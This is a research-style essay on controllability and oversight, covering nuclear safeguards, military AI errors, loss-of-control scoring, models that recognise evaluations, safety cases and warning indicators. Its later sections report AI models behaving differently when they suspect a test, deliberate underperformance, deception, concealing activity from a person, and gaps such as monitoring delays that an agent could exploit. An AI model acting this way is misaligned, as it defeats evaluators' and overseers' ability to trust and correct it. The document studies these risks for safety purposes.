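Safety measures could also create new dangers. The B-52 that crashed near Thule in 1968 had been circling partly to watch the early-warning radar station there. If commanders lost contact with the station, the crew could tell them whether it had been attacked or had merely broken down. But if the plane had crashed into the station, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they would have in a Soviet attack.

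Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained this history better. He was especially pessimistic about learning, because officers who reported a near miss risked blame and their superiors tended to treat each near miss as proof that the system worked. High-reliability researchers can reply that no accidental launch has ever occurred, and that a check stopped every false alarm, as the designers of a layered system intend. A 1980 Senate report counted roughly 150 fairly serious false alarms over eighteen months, only a handful of which led the armed forces to raise the readiness of bombers or missiles.

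Both sides have a point. The false alarms show that individual layers fail often, while the absence of launches shows that the layers have never all failed together. But with 95% confidence, about 65 years of missile warning without an accidental war rule out only yearly risks above about 4.5%. A yearly risk of 1% would easily fit the record, and it would make such a war more likely than not within a century. The record also comes mostly from peacetime, when officers had good reason to think an attack unlikely. During a war, they might have less reason to doubt the same alarm.

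### Danzig's case against relying on human oversight

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, argued in 2018 that keeping people in the loop is "of little and declining benefit". His report that year, *Technology Roulette*, published by the think tank Center for a New American Security, predicts that complex, opaque and interacting military technologies will cause accidents that nobody can reliably estimate or prevent. Deterrence does not prevent such accidents, because it only discourages deliberate attacks.

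As Breaking Defense presents the argument, human oversight is weak mainly because people rely on machines for the facts. Captains and missile crews rarely see enemy ships or missiles themselves. They see a screen on which computers have combined readings from radars, satellites and drones. If the software wrongly attributes a cyberattack to Russia, a person still decides whether to retaliate, but the target would be the wrong country. Danzig also points to 1914, when the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without attacking France. His generals told him that the mobilisation plan was too intricate to change. He had the authority to refuse it, but his staff had prepared no other plan.

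Human oversight becomes less useful as machines get faster and better. In a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in 2025, an AI system drew up military plans in under a minute, and assessors rated 97% of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* notes that the supplier had cleaned the data beforehand, and that one operator called the output an "80 percent solution". Still, a reviewer who spent 19 minutes on each plan would give up most of the gain in speed. A reviewer who was less accurate than the machine might also reject more good plans than bad ones.

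Danzig recommends relying less on the person at the end of the process and more on design. He says engineers should assume that the system will fail and limit the damage. For example, the makers of Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, set it to stop spreading after a certain date. He also wants the armed forces to use independent teams to look for weaknesses, and to plan for the aftermath of accidents as seriously as they plan for attacks. He recommends that they work with rivals such as China and Russia on reporting systems and shared contingency plans, because a virus or AI system that escaped from one country could harm others.

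The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest that Danzig understates what people can do. Officers stopped those alarms because they could check the sensors directly. His argument applies fully only where a person has nothing but the machine's output to go on. This is a good reason to preserve separate sources of information. He is right that designers are removing them, since they combine data so that people don't have to look at each source.

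War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* agrees that armies cannot keep their current form of oversight at machine speed, but concludes that they should redesign it. Allied governments would agree in advance on which judgements people must make, and would use some of the same technology to improve oversight. For example, a commander might spend an hour deciding which kinds of target are acceptable in a city, instead of 30 seconds on each target. The commander would then depend on the software to apply that decision correctly.

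### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an AI chatbot's mistake nearly led US forces to board a Chinese cargo ship. CNN reported the episode in September, citing four people who knew about it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

An analyst in US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on secret intercepts and public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the analyst, who did not notice the mistake, used AI again to turn the findings into a report that looked like any other, and sent it up the chain of command. Commanders treated it as ordinary intelligence.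 Military aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced the report, and stopped the operation.

One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". An armed boarding would have caused a serious dispute with China, but nobody knows whether it would have led to fighting. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

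Human reviewers stopped the boarding, which mattered most, but review had already failed at least twice, first with the analyst and then with the commanders who accepted the report. The analyst had the best chance to catch the mistake, because they knew a chatbot had produced the conclusion and could compare it with the manifest. Later reviewers saw the conclusion in the standard format, with no sign that it needed unusual scrutiny, and relied on a check that the analyst had not made.

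The officials in the successful review also had more time than a missile warning allows. A cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean, and a boarding party takes hours to prepare. If the same chatbot had misread a radar track, the officials might have had no time for a closer look.

Catching one error does not show how many others reviewers miss. The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that one of CNN's sources said AI tools had produced similar falsehoods elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Officials also said the rapid adoption of AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough checking, and that there was no common standard for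 verifying the tools' output. A rule requiring every report to identify AI-generated conclusions and link them to the original intelligence would have given the commanders a reason to check this one.

In the same war, on 28 February 2026, an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators found two main failures. People missed an intelligence analyst's note that the site was a school, and the computer systems did not share information. The armed forces had used AI to help choose targets in the war, but Gupta says it is unclear whether AI proposed this one, because the site had probably been on target lists for years. Human approval failed because the analyst's information did not reach the people approving the strike.

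Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked for independent investigations of both cases, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Such investigations could establish how often and how late reviewers catch these kinds of errors.

### AI in nuclear command

No country is known to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that people must keep control of these weapons. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are a low priority for the Pentagon's AI projects, although work continues in areas such as protecting the command network against hackers.

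Some people think the danger is exaggerated. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that democratic leaders would lose office if they proposed trusting AI with nuclear war, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share such power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission alone can order a launch. This argument is persuasive about the launch decision, but a leader who keeps that decision may still rely on AI for information. The ship incident shows how false information can lead people to act even when they have full formal power to refuse.

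AI is more likely to influence nuclear decisions through early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a Pentagon plan to combine data from satellites, radars and other sources and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to reduce false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI might also detect faulty sensors, which would have helped in some past false alarms.

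Fewer false alarms would be a gain, but each remaining one would be harder to dismiss. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 per year, and the warning system would always detect it. If the system also gives one false alarm a year, the chance that a given alarm is real is about 0.1%. If a better system gives one false alarm a century, the chance rises to about 9%. Officers would be right to take such an alarm more seriously, but few would have any experience of a false one. The danger would be greater if the software merged all the sensors into one assessment, because officers could then lose the separate readings they used to identify the errors of 1979 and 1980. Designers could keep those readings available on equipment that does not depend on the AI.

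The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation asks what Petrov would have done with dozens of simultaneous alerts, all marked as highly certain. He would have had little time to doubt them, and he would have lost his main reason for doubt, which was the small number of missiles reported.

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that leaders may have only minutes to decide if they plan to launch before incoming missiles land, but days or weeks in other crises. A country whose submarines could retaliate after an attack can wait for proof before responding. Giving up plans to launch on warning would therefore protect against both AI and sensor errors, but it would put land-based missiles at risk.

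### The case for fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, wants every country with nuclear weapons to examine these problems in fail-safe reviews. Here "fail-safe" refers to a whole nuclear force, not a single device. A review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that the weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

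NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) argues that AI has undermined assumptions that earlier reviews may have relied on: that systems behaved largely as designed, that engineers could test them adequately, and that human judgement was central to decisions. AI now supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, so it may influence how leaders interpret a warning long before anyone considers a launch. Most people who build the leading AI models do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand the models. NTI had heard similar concerns in interviews with 32 experts. NTI (2025) reports a worry that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI and other technologies can make the information people use less reliable.

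The idea is sensible, and the reviewers should be independent, because the American armed services long put off fixing weapons that their own engineers considered unsafe. But periodic review suits equipment that stays the same for years. A company may replace an AI model several times between reviews, and each version could behave differently. Nuclear forces would have to keep the same version between reviews or test every replacement before installing it. Reviewers would also need to look outside the nuclear command network, since a false report from an ordinary intelligence office could start a crisis.

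### Why a leader might want an automated threat

A country might have a strategic reason to remove the human decision. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand (or Perimeter) to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. The system monitored for signs of a nuclear attack. If it also lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level officer, which still kept a human in the loop.

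Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, worry that a country could use automation for aggression. They imagine Russia invading Estonia and threatening a nuclear attack if NATO helps. NATO might doubt the threat because Russia would be inviting its own destruction and leaders have treated the use of nuclear weapons as taboo since 1945. If a computer would carry out the threat regardless, neither fear of retaliation nor the taboo could make anyone hold back at the last moment.

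Suppose NATO values saving Estonia at 5 units and counts a nuclear attack as a loss of 100. It should intervene only if it puts the chance of an attack below 5%. If it thinks there is a 2% chance that a human leader would carry out the threat, the expected loss is 2 and it intervenes. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that an automated system would do so, the expected loss is 20 and it stays out.

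Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. Respondents read about an imaginary invasion of Estonia and a Russian nuclear threat. They found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. A real government would have weeks of intelligence, advice from allies and its own threats to consider. It would also wonder whether the automation was real, because Russia would have good reason to keep a secret off switch and other countries could hardly inspect the software to rule one out.

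An automated threat works only to the extent that the other side believes nobody can stop it. A leader who wants to frighten an opponent therefore has to give up the freedom to refuse to attack, which is what makes a human in the loop useful. The automated system would also have nobody like Petrov to question a false alarm. If it mistook a training exercise for an intervention, it would attack, and both countries would suffer.

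### Three nuclear safeguards for military AI

Automation could also weaken control of ordinary armed forces by replacing soldiers who can refuse orders. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, published by the research organisation Forethought, describes an army as a network in which commanders break large orders into smaller ones and pass them down. The system depends on obedience, but people at every level can question an order, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is clearly illegal. A corrupt or mistaken order therefore does not automatically spread through the whole force.

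Replacing these people with perfectly obedient machines would remove that check. Torges sees this starting with drones that follow a crewed aircraft and continuing with lead drones that direct whole swarms. At the extreme, one person would command a fully automated force. A foreign hacker, an officer planning a coup, or an AI system with the wrong goals would then need to take over only one point of control. The risk grows well before that, because it depends on how few such points control a decisive share of the force.

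Nuclear commanders have long had to manage overwhelming force in very few hands, and Torges proposes adapting three kinds of safeguard from them:

- Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Commanders would use cryptographic codes to prove where an order came from, and engineers would protect the systems that carry it.
- Containment limits how much of the force any one point can reach. It also means avoiding a single flaw that every machine shares, so that one successful attack causes only partial damage.
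- Soundness of command is a check on the orders themselves. More than one person might have to agree before the force acts, or units lower down might refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Commanders have good reasons to want integrity and containment, which protect their control from outsiders and faulty machines. But soundness restricts the commanders themselves, and usually no one can introduce it without their agreement. An authentication code would not stop a genuine order from a president who had decided to seize power.

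Two officers must act together to launch an American land-based missile, but they check whether the order is authentic, not whether it is wise. The president can give the order without anyone's agreement. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

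Commanders can also legitimately object that checks on their orders will sometimes block proper ones, a problem similar to the always/never problem in weapons. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through ten people in turn, and each has a 20% chance of refusing it. The order gets through 11% of the time. If automation leaves just two people in the chain, it gets through 64% of the time. But if each person also wrongly refuses 1% of proper orders, a chain of ten blocks nearly 10% of them, while a chain of two blocks about 2%. In a war, a commander may worry more about proper orders being blocked than about illegal ones getting through, especially if the enemy has already automated its forces.

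This is why Torges wants the grounds for refusal to be narrow. Engineers could in principle build an AI system that refuses clearly illegal orders, but it would have to judge legality from information that other machines supply, and an attacker might learn how to trigger a refusal. Somebody would also have to write the refusal rules, and commanders might see that as giving an outsider a veto. Gupta notes that the American government has already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the safety limits on its models. Armed forces would probably accept refusal rules more readily from a legislature than from a supplier, but a president who wanted sole control could still oppose the rules.

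## How controllability is assessed

People need evidence that a refusal rule, a strong link or an off switch will work before they rely on it. They can look at past records, calculate the chance of failure, study how people and machines control the whole system, or run tests. All of these methods can mislead, and test results for AI models have become harder to trust because the models increasingly recognise tests.

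### What a clean record proves

If n independent trials, such as the aircraft carriers' landings, all succeed, they show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate p is below about 3/n. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where the left side is the probability that all n trials succeed. Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

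None of Donnell's 32 nuclear weapon accidents caused a nuclear explosion, which puts the chance of one at no more than about 9% per accident. Supporting Walske's limit of one in a million in the same way would take about 3 million accidents without a nuclear explosion. The record is too short to show whether the true chance was that small. Even if it had been 5% per accident, the United States would have had a 19% chance of getting through all 32 without a nuclear explosion.

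Even 9% is too optimistic, because the calculation treats all the accidents as alike. An early weapon that did not contain its nuclear material could not have produced a nuclear explosion, so its crash is no evidence about whether the switches work. If 12 of the 32 accidents were of that kind, the other 20 would rule out only a chance above about 14%. Most of the accidents also involved old designs, so they provide little evidence about how safe or unsafe a modern weapon with strong and weak links is.

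Software tests are easier to repeat. Nobody could burn 3 million warheads, but a company could run an AI model through 3 million short tasks. If it failed none of them, the result would support a failure rate below one in a million, though only for that version of the model and for tasks like those in the test. At a rate of one in a million, a product that handles 100 million requests a day would still fail about a hundred times a day.

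### Fault trees and shared causes

Engineers can't observe 3 million accidents, so they try to calculate the chance of a rare accident from the chances of more common events, using fault trees like those Sandia's contractors drew. They multiply the probabilities when several failures must all happen, and add them when any one failure is enough. Adding is accurate as long as the probabilities are small.

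A shared cause of failure can invalidate this calculation, as with the backup pumps that had the same maintenance crew. If three barriers each fail in 1 in 100 crashes, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in 1 in a million crashes. But if 1 in 1,000 crashes causes a fire hot enough to defeat all three, the chance of losing every barrier is about 1 in 1,000. Making each barrier ten times more reliable would hardly reduce that chance.

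An engineer who uses a fault tree to claim a failure probability of one in a million must show that shared causes of failure are rarer than that. This is no easier to establish from accident records than the original figure. The hard part of the problem is now in the assumption that failures are independent, where people are less likely to notice it.

Sandia still draws fault trees, and its engineers also use them to find single faults, and occasionally pairs, that could defeat a safety feature, as Donnell explains. They then apply stricter control to design changes and manufacturing for the parts involved. This use depends on the tree's structure and does not require accurate probabilities.

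Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered fault trees for AI and decided against them. A fault tree traces an accident to parts that failed, usually after some triggering event, but people could lose control of an AI system gradually without any part failing. The probabilities in the tree would also be guesses, because analysts have no agreed list of the steps that lead to a catastrophic loss of control and no past cases to study, and tests of what models are inclined to do are still immature. Analysts of cyberattacks, by comparison, have a standard catalogue of the steps attackers take and decades of records.

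### Safety as a control problem

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed an alternative called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a loss of control. A safe system stays within certain limits, and an accident happens when the people or mechanisms that should keep it there fail to do so, whether because a part broke or for another reason. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out that a system can become dangerous even if every AI in it works exactly as its developers trained it to.

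The method that goes with STAMP is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. The Boeing 737 MAX can illustrate its steps:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses. Here the loss is the death of the people on board, and one hazard is a plane that dives while its pilots are trying to climb.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what information comes back. Both the pilots and MCAS can move the stabiliser. MCAS gets the angle of attack from one vane, and nothing tells the pilots directly that MCAS is acting.
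3. They go through the commands and ask when each would be unsafe. A command can be missing when the system needs it, harmful when given, too early or too late, or wrong in length. MCAS's order to lower the nose is unsafe when the plane is not close to a stall. The pilots' use of the cutout switches is unsafe if it comes too late.
4. They look for scenarios that would produce each unsafe command. The vane might be faulty, or the pilots might not know that MCAS exists.

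The third and fourth steps of STPA require analysts to ask what MCAS would do with a false reading, even if they consider the vane reliable. But the example does not prove that STPA would have prevented the two crashes, because someone who applies it afterwards knows what to look for.

STPA produces a list of ways to lose control and of constraints that would prevent them, but not a probability. Barrett and colleagues add prompts for analysing AI at each point of the control loop, including the controller's model of the world, its sensors and its delays. They do not address whether anyone should build more capable systems, and they consider it an open question whether the method would work for a superintelligence.

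### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues tried STPA and two related methods on an AI agent that writes code for the company that developed it. They chose this setting because such an agent can change the company's own software, possibly including the systems that train and test AI models. The company is fictional, but they based it on the safety policies and reports of real developers. They assumed that it logged and monitored the agent's work, restricted what the agent could access, and normally required a person to review code before it went into use. They defined loss of control as people no longer being able to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

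One hazard identified with STPA is that the safeguards may not match the abilities of the model in use. One unsafe command is a late order to stop the agent. Even if nothing has broken, the company might be slow to approve the order, or the alert might sit in a queue. The public material on monitoring includes a delay of 30 minutes, during which an agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 180 actions. In the UK AI Security Institute's test in July, the delay was three days.

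In the second method, STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), analysts treat the developers' published policies as a design and look for gaps. The policies do not specify who keeps the access rules up to date, who assesses catastrophic risks, who can pause or restrict a deployment, or who reports incidents. They name someone who may widen the use of a model before an audit, but nobody who may narrow it. A company may well have assigned these jobs without publishing the fact, but outsiders cannot tell. If a policy leaves out who can stop a deployment, they have little reason to believe that anyone will.

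The third method, FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method), asks whether safeguards that all work could still weaken through ordinary use. The researchers describe four ways this might happen:

- The company grants more exceptions to its rules, drops alarms that have never caught anything, and gives the same reviewers more code to read. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressure to work faster lies behind them all, so the safeguards weaken together.
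- The company switches to a stronger model overnight while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
- The agent writes more and more of the code, tests and documentation. People and programs then judge its new work against standards that it helped to set.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation together with its code, and check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging it independently. A careful reviewer with plenty of time could make the same mistake.

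The first of these is a shared cause, like the hot fire, but it develops over months, so a fault tree drawn on the day the company introduced its safeguards would not include it.

The methods also limited the study. FRAM is meant for analysts who can watch people work, but the researchers had only published descriptions of how the work should be done. They therefore could not confirm that any of the four patterns occurs in a real company, or rank the dangers by likelihood. Other analysts might have drawn a different control structure. The researchers used language models to propose scenarios and patterns, so their list may have gaps that those models share. They checked the proposals and discarded two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality management.

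A more serious limitation of FRAM for AI is that it assumes people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately worked around the controls would violate that assumption. The four patterns are more plausible because they do not require such intent, but they leave out deliberate evasion, which is what worries many researchers most.

The study is useful in practice because of the measurements it suggests. A company can count how many exceptions it has granted and how old they are, how much agent-written code each reviewer handles, and how long it takes to act on an alert. If the code doubles while the number of reviewers stays the same, the company has a reason to act before anything goes wrong. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summaries of these figures and giving the details to an auditor in confidence, since the details could help an attacker.

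### A score for loss of control

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to measure the danger from a model directly. They borrowed an idea from criminology, that harmful acts need a motive, the ability to carry them out and weak control. They divided these three factors into 13 aspects and measured them with 29 tasks:

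| Factor | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias towards AI, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) |
| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, hacking, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
| Monitoring evasion | Awareness of its situation, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion, sabotage |

Each factor gets the average of its aspects, from 0 to 1, and the loss-of-control score is the product:

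LoC = M × C × E.

A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.5 for evasion would score 0.12, the product of the three. The factors are multiplied on the idea that all three are necessary, so a very capable model with no misaligned motive would score zero. The 13 models in the study scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These scores are not probabilities, and nobody knows what score would mean that people were about to lose control.

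To test whether the score predicts failures, the researchers ran the models through 20 simulated scenarios with 20 variations each, for a total of 400 cases. A case counted as a failure if the model completed the harmful action and a monitoring model missed it. The correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84 across the 13 models, but 0.57 across individual pairs of a model and a scenario. Squared, these correlations mean that the score accounts for about 71% of the variation between models but only about 32% between pairs. The score is therefore much better at ranking models than at predicting which situations will lead to failures.

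Thirteen models are also a small sample. By the standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, so the true relationship could be anywhere from moderate to nearly perfect. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation assumes that the models are independent, and five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and probably resemble one another.

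The design of the scenarios is a bigger problem. The researchers built each scenario by combining one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from their own list, and they calculated the score for individual scenarios from those same three aspects. A model that does well on separate tests of hacking and deceiving a monitor should also do well on a task that involves both. The result is useful because it shows that short, cheap tests can predict longer tests of the same behaviour, but it does not show that either kind of test predicts a real loss of control.

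Some of the tasks may also measure something other than what their names suggest. In one scenario, an agent must analyse and then delete a piece of malicious software, but is also instructed to keep a hidden copy. An agent that keeps the copy may be obeying its instructions rather than following a motive of its own. The danger would then be that someone could misuse the agent. Half of the curiosity score is based on how often a model asks for clarification of ambiguous requests, which most users would consider good behaviour.

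Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from simulations and that multiplication may be too simple a way to combine the factors. But they show that capability alone does not explain the results, since GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite a similar capability score. Researchers can also use the separate scores to decide what to fix. The team fine-tuned one Qwen model only on the motives where it had scored badly, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25% with almost no loss of general ability. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect from that model reduced the rate to 22%.

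A stronger test would fix the scores in advance and compare them with misbehaviour that other people record in real use. It would have to be quick, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all replaced the models the study tested with stronger ones by the time it appeared in November 2026.

### Models that recognise tests

Testers assume that a model behaves in tests as it would in real use, and this assumption is getting weaker. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

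If a model that can recognise tests goes through 1,000 of them without misbehaving, the 3/n rule would normally put its rate of misbehaviour below 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and they rule out only rates above about 7%. Even some of those 40 may not count, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

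Models are also fairly good at spotting tests when asked directly. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best.

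Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and researchers disagree about how often that happens. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a large effect in an informal experiment from November 2026. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when one added line told it that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice tested only one task this way and calls the findings tentative. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open models in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most small effects on their answers.

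Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Much seemed to depend on what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. The test and the real cases matched only approximately, but the result makes it harder to justify correcting test scores with a simple safety margin, since the error can go in either direction.

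Developers could at least measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, and publish the results. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, it found that this awareness had influenced a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the model is safer or less safe than it looked. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. That was the right decision if the evaluator had no way to estimate the effect.

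Making tests more realistic helps to stop models from recognising them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that when the UK institute gave four models simulated work as research assistants in an AI company, they could not reliably distinguish these scenarios from real use. But newer models may recognise scenarios that earlier ones did not. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, stronger models more easily notice inconsistent responses from simulated tools. Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition of a test by adjusting its internal signals. This worked on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to behave differently in tests, but they already knew what they were looking for.

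Monitoring models under real conditions avoids the need for a convincing imitation of those conditions. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as using a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to judge whether it is doing what people intended, so that people or automated safeguards can step in. However, a company cannot use monitoring to decide whether to release a model in the first place, and it finds only the problems that the monitors can detect.

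OpenAI's six models also flagged a possible test in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. Uncertainty about whether a situation is real would be an unreliable safeguard against bad behaviour, because it would fail whenever a model was confident that the situation was real, and those may be the situations in which it can do the most harm.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators in the 1990s, and it still does. Operators must explain why their platforms are safe, instead of just following a list of rules.

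Sandia writes a similar document, called a nuclear safety specification, for each weapon. According to Donnell, it explains how independent, passive safeguards meet the requirements in all conditions from manufacture to retirement, and reviewers from inside and outside the design organisation examine the work. The central argument is that the weak link fails before the barriers do.

AI developers have less to build on, but in 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several arguments they could use. A developer might argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that people can trust it not to try. Li and colleagues say that safety cases across the industry rely mainly on evidence from tests. A model that recognises tests therefore weakens all three arguments, though not equally. The first fails if the model deliberately underperforms.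 Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers this possible. The third fails if the model behaves well only when it suspects a test. The second is affected least, because testers can order a model to attack the safeguards and see which attacks succeed, though they still have to know that it tried its hardest.

Today a good safety case could justify a narrow decision, such as running one version of a coding agent on a network with no outside connection. The case would rest mainly on the network's isolation, which an engineer can check. A safety case could not justify connecting a general-purpose model to a power grid by claiming a one-in-a-million chance of serious misbehaviour, because nobody has evidence for such a figure. The developer would also have to revise the case whenever the model or its surroundings changed.

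A safety case can become a formality if its writers already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with more than thirty years of service must be safe. They should have looked for reasons to doubt that record.

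### Warning levels

Warning indicators ask for less evidence than a safety case, since they are meant to show when danger is growing. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They propose watching for seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. They say that all seven have already appeared somewhere in experiments, research or products. Their scale has six levels, which in shortened form are:

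| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs anywhere |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two signs in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three signs in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls no longer work, and the harm is on a large scale |

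Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and two careful analysts using the scale could reach ratings three levels apart. The UK institute's incident in July 2026 happened in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But Mythos 5 deceived a real person and concealed its activity, which fits parts of level 4.

The scale also counts incidents without adjusting for how many opportunities there were. If companies use ten times as many agents and each agent misbehaves half as often, the number of incidents rises fivefold even though the agents have improved. The rate is the better measure for judging a model, but the total also matters for judging the danger to society, so a useful warning system would report both.

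A rise in the warning level can justify tighter restrictions, but a low level is weak grounds for relaxing them. It may only mean that nobody is looking carefully, or that models behave well when they are being watched. Waiting for level 4 would be risky. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that by then companies may already be using the systems on a large scale, and the systems may act too fast for people to respond. Companies and governments would do better to decide in advance what they will do at levels 2 and 3. For example, a company could agree to cut off an agent's internet access after a second similar incident, without first having to establish why the agent acted as it did.

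## How dual-use technologies are governed

A company that cuts off an AI agent's internet access after a second incident acts before it fully understands the problem. Governments have to make similar decisions about whole technologies, and they also have to deal with rival countries and companies that may not adopt the same restrictions.

### Acting before the harm is clear

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could easily change how it develops, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, companies have invested in the technology and people have come to depend on it, so they resist controls.

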